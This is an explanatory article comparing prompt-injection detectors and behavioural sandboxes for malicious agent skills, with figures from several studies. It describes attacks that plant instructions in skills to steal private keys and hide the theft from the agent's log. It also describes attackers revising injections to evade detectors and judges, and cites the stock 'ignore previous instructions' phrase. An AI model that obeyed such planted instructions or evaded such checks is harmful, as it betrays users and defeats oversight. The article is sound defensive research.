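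Liu tested two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and gave each one the user's request. The larger judge, Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't have memorised the AgentDojo benchmark because its training data ended in December 2023, six months before the benchmark's release. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Some of these attacks used the old demand to ignore previous instructions, so not all of the wording was new. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. The threshold depended on about six of the 585 harmless outputs, the ones with the highest scores.

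The same judge caught 78.3% of the τ-bench attacks and 8.3% of those in BIPIA. Part of the reason may be that Liu asked the judge whether the text tried to make the assistant perform actions or tasks that the user hadn't requested. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 61–69% of BIPIA's attacks on programming tasks, but 1% of injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu didn't try asking the judges other questions, so it is unclear how much a better one would help.

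Fomin tested four versions of the question on the same Llama model, which caught between 11% and 93% of a set of indirect injections depending on the version. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts overall and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes it unusable for an agent that reads email. A judge's detection rate therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

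A detector can also miss attacks because its threshold was set on different data. *Confidently Wrong* tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on 150 injections, placed in emails and tables, that told a model to change the form of its output, for instance by translating it. The judge usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.909. But it missed 80.5% of the attacks when it used a fixed threshold from a collection of standalone prompts, where that threshold had given a 1% false-positive rate.

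These two figures are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every attack scores 0.3, every harmless document scores 0.05 and the threshold is 0.8. The judge would rank every attack above every harmless document but flag no attacks. In the test, the judge flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of the intended rate. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks without exceeding the intended rate of false alarms. But to find that threshold, a developer needs to notice that the scores have shifted and to have harmless documents of the kind the agent will read.

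In the same study, ProtectAI v2 and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of these attacks, and the smaller version missed 97%. A new threshold would have helped these three classifiers much less, because their AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks they missed had an average score below 0.01, which a developer would normally read as near certainty that a text is safe.

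A judge is also vulnerable because it follows instructions, and the text it examines can address it directly. *Confidently Wrong* added a line addressed to the judge to about 210 malicious inputs, and the share that the judge missed rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same line made the attacks easier for the trained classifiers to detect. The share missed by the larger Prompt Guard 2 fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. These results support using a judge and a classifier together, at least against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them.

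### Reading a model's internal activations

Some detectors are probes, simple classifiers whose input is a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text. A probe adds little computation if the agent's own model is already processing the text, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have. Fomin's detectors were probes, and across four models their AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale when the dataset was unfamiliar. Results on particular datasets varied far more. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on that dataset, while a probe built in the same way on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. In Fomin's tests, the Llama probe still caught more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2 at matched false-positive rates, even though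 the probe hadn't trained on the dataset under test.

A probe may also respond to the presence of an attack without indicating whether it will succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods of reading a model's internals, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models, and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it didn't. On a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, PIShield, a probe trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones, had an AUC of 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, had an AUC of 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. On the second model, from Google's Gemma family, PIShield again did better on failed attacks and Attention Tracker did better on successful ones.

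Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant attacks are easy for a model to recognise and refuse, so a detector trained on the presence of an attack does best on the attacks least likely to succeed. They adapted all five methods to a common format and deliberately strengthened some of the attacks, so the figures don't rank the original detectors, but they do show why a single detection rate can mislead. *Confidently Wrong* found that text classifiers were about as likely to catch injections that would work as those that would fail. The injections missed by ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 succeeded against two small models 38–44% of the time, and those they caught would have succeeded 37–46% of the time.

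### Attacks revised against the detector

Except for the judge test with an added line, all the detection rates above come from attacks that nobody had revised to evade the detector being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the defence they were facing. The defences were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own safety rules. They included text detectors and behavioural checks such as MELON and DataSentinel. The researchers used automated search and human attackers to revise the attacks on each defence according to how it responded. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

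Those defences are now at least a year old, and the figures don't apply directly to detectors released in 2026. The figures also measure what a persistent attacker can eventually achieve, so they aren't comparable with the share of ordinary attacks that a detector misses. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness on a smaller scale. According to Munirathinam, the adaptive attacks in that study got past eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

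Later work has found similar failures in newer detectors. One component of prompt-shield compares a text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks in their original form, but none after Munirathinam revised them with knowledge of its published synonym list. *Confidently Wrong* used a program without access to the detectors' internals to rewrite injections as innocuous prose. The detectors missed nearly all of the rewritten injections, and a separate check found that some still worked on a model.

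Munirathinam proposes combining detectors that rely on different signals. In a second test, Munirathinam revised 20 attacks to get past the writing-style component. All 20 did, but the complete prompt-shield tool blocked every one, and it still blocked 14 with its trained classifier switched off. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because an attacker who knew about the complete tool would revise the attacks to get past all of its components, not just one.

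Liu's comparison included no adaptive attacks, so Horizon-Labs' lead applies only to fixed attacks. Liu expects that an attacker who targeted any of the fifteen detectors would lower that detector's detection rate, and treats the published rates as upper bounds.

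## How a behavioural sandbox runs suspect content and reaches a verdict

A behavioural sandbox has an agent act on suspect content and bases its verdict on the effects, whereas a text detector reads the content. Designs differ, but all need six parts, which the table shows for the document-converter skill with the planted line about the user's private key.

| Part | Purpose | Converter example |
|---|---|---|
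| Content | The item under test | The skill's folder of instructions and scripts |
| Agent | Reads the content and acts on it | A coding agent with a request to convert a file |
| Decoys | Give an attack something to steal | A fake private key in the usual location |
| Sensors | Record what happens | A list of opened files, started programs and network connections |
| Decision rule | Separates harmful records from harmless ones | No secret may reach an unlisted address |
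| Verdict | Tells the user or marketplace what to do | Malicious |

### Why an agent has to drive the run

An ordinary virus is a program, so a sandbox can run it. Sandboxes for software packages likewise run an installation script or another fixed starting point. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, explain that this isn't enough for agent skills, because the harmful part may be a sentence in the skill's instruction file, which has no effect until a language model reads it and acts on it. If the converter's instructions tell the agent itself to read and send the key, a tester who ran only the skill's scripts would see nothing wrong. An injection in an email may contain no program to run.

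The agent loads a skill's full instructions only when a request matches the skill, so testers also have to write a task, and the task they choose affects what the run can reveal. Zhao and colleagues write tasks that sound like ordinary requests but should lead the agent to a passage that an earlier analysis found suspicious. If they suspect a skill of stealing a private key, they may ask the agent to work on a private code repository, which gives it a legitimate reason to look for the key.

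*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tests skills with both ordinary requests and hostile ones, which probe for weaknesses such as abuse of privileges. Hostile requests may bring out more behaviour, but they make it harder to tell whether the harm came from the skill or the tester. The benchmark upgrades a skill from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the record contains a concrete harmful action attributable to the skill.

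Running suspect content through an agent is less predictable than running ordinary malware. The agent may refuse the planted instruction, misunderstand the task, or act differently on the next run. The result also depends on which agent and model are used. Ji and colleagues tested skills with opencode, a coding agent, running a DeepSeek model, and a tester can replace either. A "safe" verdict from that combination doesn't guarantee that a user's own agent would behave the same way.

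### Choosing the content and preparing the environment

Running a skill in a sandbox takes longer than scanning its text. SkillDetonate, Ji and colleagues' sandbox, needed about 153 seconds per skill, compared with about 21 seconds for a popular scanner from Cisco. Some testers therefore run only the skills that another method has already flagged. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* required flags from both its own first-stage review and an independent marketplace scanner before a run. Zhao and colleagues ran only the 2,473 of 66,157 skills that their analysis of the files had picked out.

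Filtering saves time but has the same weakness as text detectors: a skill whose wording is new to the filter never reaches the sandbox, however obvious its behaviour would have been. A large marketplace wouldn't have to filter because of cost alone. At SkillDetonate's speed, running all 66,157 skills would take one machine about 117 days, or 117 machines about one day, and would use about 930 million tokens of model input and output. Bühler and colleagues, a university team, used about 2 billion tokens in a single set of experiments.

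The environment has to keep the agent away from the tester's own files. Several of these systems use Docker containers, which separate the agent's files and processes from the rest of the machine but share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy instead uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Every run of the same kind starts from an identical disk, so nothing one skill leaves behind can affect the next.

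Testers then add fake secrets that a malicious skill might steal. Zhao and colleagues create a fake home directory with credential files, project files and the settings where programs often store passwords. None of the credentials work, and each sensitive one contains a canary, a value unique to that run. If the canary later appears in an outgoing request, the tester knows which skill took it and in which run.

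The protective sandboxes built into coding agents block a forbidden action, so any later steps that depend on it never happen. AgentSpy instead lets the attack run to completion, so every step that breaks a rule can raise an alert.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, took a more cautious approach, instructing the agent to carry out only safe local steps with harmless dummy inputs. The agent was to skip any dangerous step, record what it had skipped and why, and continue with the rest of the skill. This reduces the risk of real damage, but the evidence for the most dangerous steps then depends on the agent recognising them from the text.

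### What the agent's own log leaves out

The easiest record to collect is the agent's own log, which lists its tool calls, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. The log doesn't show what a script does after the agent starts it, as in the converter example.

Bühler and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a skill for checking academic citations. They added an instruction telling the agent to run a maintenance script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then runs the citation check the user expects. The agent's log contains one successful tool call, so a reviewer relying on the log would see no sign of the theft.

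AgentSpy also records system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file or connect to another computer. In the citation example, the system calls show an upload program opening a private key and then connecting to the outside server. AgentSpy raises two alerts, one for reading the key and one for contacting an address that isn't on the task's list of permitted addresses. Each alert identifies the process responsible.

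The same gap appears in harmless runs. In another run of the citation task, the agent wrote a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The agent's log recorded one action, while the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref.

System-level records also don't depend on the accuracy of the agent's log, which contains only what the agent reports about itself. Some model providers encrypt the written reasoning as well. The operating system handles every file access the same way, whether the agent acted directly, delegated the work to a script or followed an injected instruction. Sensors can catch delegated work only if they also follow the processes the agent starts, so *MalSkillBench* monitors all of those processes and their descendants.

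Sensors at this level pick up a lot of irrelevant activity. The agent contacts its own model throughout the run, so *MalSkillBench* excludes that traffic, and AgentSpy puts the model provider on its list of permitted addresses. AgentSpy also starts recording only after it has installed the software the task needs. Without these exclusions, an ordinary run would look full of suspicious connections.

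The agent's log is still useful because system calls don't show what an action means. If an agent sends email through a web service, a legitimate message and a stolen file may both appear as encrypted connections to the same service. The tool call shows the recipient and the text. If an attack changes only the agent's answer, as in the restaurant example, the answer is the evidence. Zhao and colleagues collect tool calls, process activity and network traffic together so that each can provide details missing from the others.

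### How SkillDetonate follows a secret

A list of system calls can show that a program opened a key and that some program later contacted an outside address, but not that the key was sent there. SkillDetonate addresses this with taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows the label wherever the data goes. The technique is older than language-model agents. Ji and colleagues cite TaintDroid, a 2010 system that used it to monitor smartphone apps.

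Agents create two new problems for taint tracking. A skill can write new instructions for the agent during the run, so the files the tester installed may not be the only ones that matter. A secret can also pass through the language model, which reads it as text and later writes a new command. Conventional taint tracking follows data from one program instruction to the next and can't establish which part of a model's input led to which words in its output.

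#### Instructions written during the run

Some malicious skills contain no harmful instructions at installation, because a bundled script writes them to a new file later. A scanner that reads the installed files will miss these instructions, and so will a sandbox whose agent never opens the new file.

SkillDetonate therefore tests the skill's installed files plus every file the skill creates inside its own folder during the run, a set Ji and colleagues call the skill's closure. A virtual filesystem, a layer of software between the agent and the disk, handles each file access and tracks which files belong to the skill. When a new file in the folder has an extension typical of written instructions, SkillDetonate feeds the file's contents back to the agent in the same session. The agent then acts on them as if they had come with the skill.

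The file's extension and location determine whether this happens. An instruction file in an unusual format might not qualify. A file outside the skill's folder wouldn't, although creating it there could break the permitted-folders rule described below.

#### A marker in place of each secret

The virtual filesystem also controls what the agent and its programs get when they try to open a file. If the file belongs to the skill, they get its real contents. If it's outside the skill and on the tester's list of sensitive files, such as private keys and password files, they get a marker instead. Each marker is a short string with its own number, and SkillDetonate records which file it stands for. For any other file, the filesystem reports that it doesn't exist.

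The agent can't leak a real secret because it never receives one. The markers also make it possible to trace a secret through the model. Each marker is a new, meaningless string that the model would not otherwise produce, so if a marker from one tool output appears in a later command, that command must contain data from the sensitive file. Tracing works only while the marker remains recognisable, so it could fail if the model rewrote the marker in another form.

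SkillDetonate also follows markers within a program by attaching the label to the value itself, so the label survives if the program encodes the value before sending it. To follow markers across programs, it uses the system calls to build a graph of files and processes. A process that reads a labelled file passes the label to every file it writes afterwards, and any process that reads one of those files receives the label too.

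The graph records reads and writes without inspecting the bytes, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't remove the label, and SkillDetonate doesn't need to decrypt outgoing traffic. A tester who searches traffic for a canary, by contrast, could miss one that a script had encrypted. But the graph can produce false positives. If a script read the key and then wrote an unrelated report, the label would pass to the report, and uploading it would look like theft.

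#### Two policies

SkillDetonate reaches its verdict by applying two policies to this record. Under the confidentiality policy, data from a sensitive file may not reach any outside address that isn't on a trusted list. The integrity policy applies once the agent has read the skill. From then on, the skill may write only to permitted folders, such as its own, and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

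The integrity policy covers attacks that steal nothing. For example, a planted line might tell the agent to delete the user's photos or install a program that gives the attacker access later. No marker leaves the machine in either case, but deleting the photos or installing the program can still break the policy.

Both policies depend on lists that the tester writes. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script sends the finished presentation to an outside server. A list of credentials wouldn't normally include presentations, so the confidentiality policy would catch this only if the tester also listed the user's documents as sensitive. Sending a secret to a trusted address also doesn't break the policy, even if the attacker has an account there.

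#### The private key, step by step

Suppose the converter skill's instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script that compresses the private key and sends it away. SkillDetonate would run the skill as follows.

1. The agent opens the skill's instruction file. The file belongs to the skill, so the agent gets the real text.
2. The agent follows the planted line and starts the script.
3. The script asks for the private key. The key is outside the skill and on the sensitive list, so the virtual filesystem returns a marker.
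4. The script compresses the marker and saves the result as a temporary file. The script has read sensitive data, so the temporary file receives the label.
5. A second program opens the temporary file, which gives that program the label, and connects to the outside address.
6. The address isn't on the trusted list. SkillDetonate reports a breach of the confidentiality policy, and the verdict is "malicious".

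If the instructions told the agent to read the key directly, the marker would enter the model's context at step 3. The agent's next command would contain the marker, and SkillDetonate could connect the command to the key even though no script or temporary file was involved.

The policy can catch an outside address that is new, because it lists trusted addresses instead of known attackers. But the agent has to reach the planted line for there to be anything to catch. Bühler and colleagues point out that the agent in SkillDetonate sees only the skill's own files and placeholders for sensitive ones, whereas AgentSpy gives it a complete task on a full operating system. An agent with no document to convert might stop before it attempts the theft.

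### Four kinds of decision rule

The same record can lead to different verdicts depending on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | How it reaches a finding | What a new attack could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour signatures | Match events against fixed patterns | An effect that no pattern covers |
| Flow policies | Check whether labelled data reaches a forbidden place | Data or destinations missing from the tester's lists |
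| Language-model judge | Asks a model to interpret the record | Text in the record that misleads the judge |
| Score | Combines weighted evidence and compares it with a threshold | Evidence with too little weight |

#### Behaviour signatures

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, the security company Permiso's commercial sandbox for skills. SandyClaw records the agent's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read stored settings. It also decrypts outgoing traffic to look for stolen data. Its detection rules use established security formats, including Sigma for system logs, Snort for network traffic and YARA for patterns in files. A language model provides a further assessment.

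These rules are also signatures, although they describe behaviour as well as text. A Snort rule for a known attacker's server won't match a new server, so checking behaviour instead of text doesn't automatically help catch zero-day injections.

AgentSpy's rules are also fixed patterns, but they are more general. They cover four kinds of event:

- reading credentials and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
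- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- contacting addresses that the task doesn't permit.

Each rule examines one system call at a time. A new address raises an alert by default, because the rule lists the permitted addresses and flags the rest. But legitimate work can break the same rules, so if a task requires connecting to a code repository, the tester has to add that repository to the list beforehand.

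A rule for single calls also can't detect harm that depends on context. In one attack that Bühler and colleagues tested, a script added an attacker's server to a project's settings as a place to send code. The change stayed inside the workspace and made no connection, so none of the rules matched. A general rule against such settings is impractical because they are harmless in many projects.

#### Flow policies

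SkillDetonate's confidentiality policy links two events that a single-call rule would examine separately. A harmless skill may read a password file to log in to one service and also download an update from another. Each event looks suspicious alone, but no data moves from the password file to the second service. When Ji and colleagues removed taint tracking and judged skills on the final event alone, false positives rose from 2% to 16%.

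Flow policies still produce some ambiguous cases. For example, a login program reads a key to prove the user's identity and then contacts a server, normally without sending the key. This looks much like theft in a graph built without examining the bytes sent. The tester has to put the server on the trusted list, which requires knowing in advance where the skill should connect.

#### A language-model judge

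*MalSkillBench* uses a language model to help decide whether a malicious skill did what its builders intended. It first runs simple pattern checks. For attacks involving code, it then gives the model a summary of the main network, file and process events and a list of expected behaviours. The model marks each behaviour as observed, not observed or ambiguous, gives a confidence level and cites the relevant events.

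For attacks through written instructions, the judge reads the agent's reply and decides whether the agent changed its behaviour as the attacker intended, noticed and refused the injection, or behaved normally. This lets a sandbox assess harm that produces no distinctive system call. *Trust Me, Import This* studies one such attack, in which a skill steers a coding agent towards software packages the attacker has chosen.

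The judge in *MalSkillBench* has an easier job than a marketplace judge would, because the benchmark can supply a list of what each attack should do. Nobody can write such a list for a zero-day injection, so a marketplace judge would have to decide for itself which events were harmful.

A language-model judge also shares some problems with text detectors. Bühler and colleagues note that such judges can give different answers to the same record, miss details and be misled by text in tool outputs. If the judge sees only a summary, it will also miss any event the summary leaves out. SkillDetonate and AgentSpy avoid these problems by using fixed rules, which always produce the same verdict from the same record. But the agent may behave differently each time it runs a skill, so verdicts may still differ between runs.

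### Combining evidence in a score

Truong-Le and colleagues' framework first scans a skill's files with 58,674 rules for suspicious patterns. A Claude model then tries out the skill in a Docker container for up to five minutes, while sensors record system calls and network traffic. Snapshots taken before and after the run show which files changed. Finally, a group of language models reads all the evidence and gives the verdict.

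The middle stage produces a score between 0 and 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, for low, medium or high severity. The framework then multiplies those points by a factor for the quality of the evidence and, in some cases, applies a limit.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about security with no identifiable source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
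| An instruction traced to the skill but not carried out | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous instruction traced to the skill and deliberately blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Behaviour observed during the run | 1.00 | None |
| Observed behaviour confirmed by several independent records | 1.15 | None |

The agent writes about attacks as well as encountering them, so its report that it refused to send credentials doesn't by itself show that the skill asked for them. If the framework traces the instruction to the skill's own files, the refusal becomes evidence of malicious intent.

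The framework combines the adjusted scores with the formula

S = min(100, e_k + 0.1·Σ_{i≠k} e_i + B).

Here e_k is the highest adjusted score, and the sum covers all the others. B is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 points that grows with the number of independent groups of evidence. The framework gives no bonus once it has directly observed malicious behaviour. The total can't exceed 100.

Suppose a run produces adjusted scores of 70, 40 and 40, and assume a bonus of 5. The score is then

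S = min(100, 70 + 0.1 × (40 + 40) + 5) = min(100, 83) = 83.

The strongest evidence contributes 70 of the 83 points, and the two weaker patterns together add 8. Averaging the scores would have given 50, and each additional weak pattern would have lowered it further, so an attacker could have hidden one serious action among many trivial ones. Adding the scores would have given 150, and this method would penalise large but harmless skills with many mildly suspicious features.

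The framework treats a score of 35 or more as malicious. A remark whose score is capped at 25 can't reach this threshold alone, which protects skills that merely discuss security. A low-severity behaviour observed during the run would score 40, enough to reach the threshold alone unless another of the framework's limits on weak evidence applied. Truong-Le and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement and development tests, and they haven't measured how much changing them would affect the results. A score of 83 doesn't mean an 83% chance that the skill is malicious.

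In the converter example, the agent should recognise the request to send a private key, skip it and record the reason. The framework can trace the request to the skill's instructions, so the pattern scores at least 85 even though nothing tried to open the key. SkillDetonate would report nothing after the same refusal. But the high score comes from the agent's understanding of the text, so for blocked actions this framework works partly as a text detector. If the agent didn't recognise an unfamiliar instruction as dangerous, the framework would have to detect it from the system-level records instead.

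The language models at the end can also overrule the sandbox's score. They flagged one harmless research skill as malicious with a final score of 92, although the sandbox had scored it 27.5. The skill's instructions included a common but risky way of installing software, and it used a password to log in to an online service, as intended. The final report described the installation command as harmless in one finding and as an attack in another. The models misinterpreted ordinary behaviour even though the run had been recorded carefully.

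### Why "inconclusive" has to be a verdict

SkillDetonate returns only "malicious" or "safe", and it counts a skill as safe if the run produces no finding. That can happen because the skill is harmless, because the agent refused the planted line, or because the run ended before the agent reached it.

Zhao and colleagues separate these cases by deciding in advance what they expect to see. Their main tool, SCS, analyses a skill without running it. A language model translates each written instruction into simple program-like steps, such as reading a file or sending data. SCS joins these steps to the skill's code in one graph and labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness, its sensitivity and the operations that produced it. It then applies fixed rules to find dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network operation. This amounts to static taint tracking, and it can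 follow a theft that begins in the written instructions and finishes in a script.

SCS flags too many harmless skills to give a final verdict alone. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five language models. The published averages imply that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues surveyed a real marketplace, they therefore ran the flagged skills in a sandbox to check each suspicious path.

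They give each path one of three results. For a suspected key theft in the converter skill, these would mean the following.

- **Confirmed:** the agent reaches the suspicious step and the evidence shows the predicted harm. For example, the canary from the fake key appears in an outgoing request.
- **Refuted:** the agent carries out the suspicious step with all the sensors working, but the predicted harm doesn't occur. The script may read the key only to log in, and the canary never leaves.
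- **Inconclusive:** the agent refuses, doesn't load the skill, runs out of time or never reaches the step. Gaps in the sensors' record also lead to this result.

A failure to reproduce the attack therefore never counts as evidence that the skill is harmless. To refute a suspicion, the tester has to show that the agent reached the relevant step. Fixed rules determine which of the three results applies, rather than the model that writes the tasks or the agent that performs them.

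Adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", can make a large difference. Suppose a tester runs 100 malicious skills with perfect sensors, and the agent follows the planted instruction in 60 of them. A sandbox with only two verdicts would label the other 40 safe, and users would install them. With a third verdict, the tester could retry those 40 with another task or model, or pass them to a person. This adds considerable work, because many harmless skills will also be inconclusive.

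Zhao and colleagues used the sandbox results to support a manual review, which confirmed 627 of the 2,473 flagged skills as malicious. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills, so there were far fewer than 627 independent attacks. The other 1,846 skills may not all be harmless, since failing to confirm a suspicion doesn't rule it out.

"Refuted" is also narrower than "safe", because it applies to one suspected path, which SCS has to find before anyone can test it. If a zero-day injection uses an operation that SCS doesn't cover, the tester has no prediction to check and no way to know which step the agent should have reached. A clean run then shows only that this agent, with this task, did nothing the sensors and rules could identify as harmful.

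## How much unfamiliar malicious content sandboxes catch

In published tests, sandboxes have caught between 84% and 98% of malicious agent skills, including skills that researchers had rewritten to get past scanners. The attacks used new text and sometimes new delivery methods, but the sandboxes' builders had already written rules against most of their effects, such as stealing files and installing programs. The tests measured false-positive rates on small samples, and even a 2% rate would flag far more harmless skills than malicious ones in a large marketplace.

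### Synthetic skills in several disguises

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a collection of synthetic skills that carry planted instructions. They used 150 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, leaving out social-engineering attacks, which they considered outside the sandbox's scope. They then made two disguised versions of every skill, one obfuscated and one packed. Both versions do what the original did, but the text that a scanner checks is different.

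Two other detectors examined the same skills. One was Cisco's scanner for agent skills. For the other, the researchers took SkillDetonate's agent, with the same DeepSeek model, and simply asked it whether each skill was malicious. Comparing the agent's answers with SkillDetonate's verdicts gives some idea of what running a skill adds to reading it.

The table shows the share of skills that each detector flagged. It includes a later test on 622 real malicious skills.

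| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Same model, reading only | Cisco scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic malicious, original | 98.0% | 55.3% | 64.0% |
| Synthetic malicious, obfuscated | 96.7% | 52.0% | 5.3% |
| Synthetic malicious, packed | 95.3% | 78.7% | 24.0% |
| Synthetic malicious, independent disguise | 89.3% | 38.0% | 84.7% |
| Real malicious, original | 87.6% | 84.1% | 98.6% |
| Real malicious, obfuscated | 83.8% | 79.4% | 10.1% |
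| Real malicious, packed | 90.5% | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| Harmless, original | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmless, obfuscated | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Harmless, packed | 0% | 38% | 30% |

Ji and colleagues' main result is that SkillDetonate detected an average of 97% of malicious synthetic skills across their original, obfuscated and packed versions. The average falls to 95% with a fourth version, disguised using VulMask, a technique that another team had published and that SkillDetonate wasn't designed to withstand. SkillDetonate caught 134 of the 150 VulMask skills, compared with 147 of the originals. Cisco's scanner caught more of the VulMask versions than of the originals, so a disguise that hinders a sandbox can make malicious skills easier for a scanner to detect.

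The comparison with Cisco favours SkillDetonate, because Ji and colleagues revised the obfuscated skills against Cisco's scanner and so subjected only Cisco to an adaptive attack. But other scanners have the same weakness. In a separate test on real malicious skills, Ji and colleagues tried both disguises against eight scanners. For each scanner, more than 90% of the skills it had originally flagged got past it once they were packed.

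The reading model caught more of the packed synthetic attacks than of the originals, but it also flagged 38% of the packed harmless skills, so it was probably reacting to the packing itself. SkillDetonate flagged none of the packed harmless skills because they did nothing its policies forbid.

Across all three versions, SkillDetonate flagged 3 of the 150 harmless items, or 2% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 5.7%). This interval treats the items as independent, but they are 50 skills in three versions each, so the true uncertainty is larger. Most harmless skills in a marketplace probably have no disguise, and SkillDetonate flagged 1 of the 50 undisguised ones (95% confidence interval 0.05% to about 11%).

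### Real malicious skills

The real skills in the table come from *MalSkillBench*, which recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and checked each one by hand. Ji and colleagues kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox and observe through system calls. SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of them on average over the three versions.

Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the undisguised skills, SkillDetonate caught 87.6%, and the reading model caught 84.1%. Running a skill helped most when its text was misleading. Cisco's rate fell to about 10% on both disguised versions, while SkillDetonate's stayed above 83%.

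Ji and colleagues label the Cisco scanner "static", but it used about 5,600 tokens per skill, so it probably used a language model as well as fixed rules. *MalSkillBench* supports this. When Cisco's scanner used a language model in its tests, it caught 98.2% of the 703 real skills, compared with less than a quarter when it used rules alone.

Ji and colleagues omitted 81 of the 703 skills, which they attribute to engineering limits. A better-equipped sandbox might be able to run those skills, but a marketplace would have to give a verdict on all 703. If SkillDetonate caught the same number of undisguised skills and missed all 81 omitted ones, its detection rate would be 77.5% instead of 87.6%.

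A larger problem is that the real skills resemble each other. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). *MalSkillBench* classifies 609 of the 703 (86.6%) as delivering malware, usually by telling the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite. A detector could therefore score well by recognising this one pattern.

VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills, almost the same rate as SkillDetonate on its 622. But it caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware and only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. Its rate fell to 21.6% on the whole benchmark, which also includes thousands of generated attacks. A rate of about 88% on the real skills is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle unfamiliar attacks. The better evidence for SkillDetonate is that its rate held up when the text changed.

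### SkillDetonate without its main components

To find out what each part contributes, Ji and colleagues removed taint tracking from SkillDetonate and repeated the test on the synthetic skills. In a separate test, they removed the component that feeds the agent any instructions a skill writes during the run.

| Version of SkillDetonate | Original attacks caught | Obfuscated attacks caught | Packed attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
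|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without following new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

Taint tracking raised SkillDetonate's average detection rate only slightly, from 95.8% to 96.7%, but it cut the number of harmless skills flagged from 24 of 150 to 3.

SkillDetonate caught 143 of the 150 packed attacks (95.3%), but without the component that follows new instructions it caught 45 (30%) and labelled the other 105 safe. Ji and colleagues invented the packed form themselves, then built a sandbox that could handle it, so the 95.3% is a detection rate for a delivery method they had anticipated. The 30% is relevant to zero-day injections because it is a rough guide to how a sandbox might have performed if its builders hadn't thought of that method.

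### Adding evidence from a run to a judgement of the text

Truong-Le and colleagues measured more directly how much running a skill adds to reading it. They used the same language models to give their framework's verdict and changed only the evidence those models received.

The researchers collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills from public sources. They developed their rules and thresholds on 560 of these, then fixed the settings and tested the framework on the remaining 140 (80 malicious and 60 harmless).

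| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and findings from scanning the files | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and evidence from the run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The F1 score comes from the numbers of catches (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*) and misses (*FN*):

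F1 = 2·*TP* / (2·*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

For the complete framework, this is 136 / (136 + 5 + 12), or 0.89.

Evidence from the run produced the largest improvement. With it, the models caught nine more malicious skills than from the content alone, and false alarms fell from 21 to 5. Without that evidence, scanning the files for suspicious patterns made the models so reluctant to call anything malicious that they missed 52 of the 80 attacks. But when the models also had evidence from the run, the scan helped them catch five more attacks without more false alarms.

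Some of the improvement may come from Claude Opus 4.8's assessment of the text rather than from observing behaviour. Claude acted as the agent in the sandbox, while smaller Qwen models gave the verdict. Claude was told to skip dangerous steps and record why, so the evidence from the run included the observations of a second, probably stronger model. Giving the Qwen models Claude's opinion of the text, without a run, would separate the two effects.

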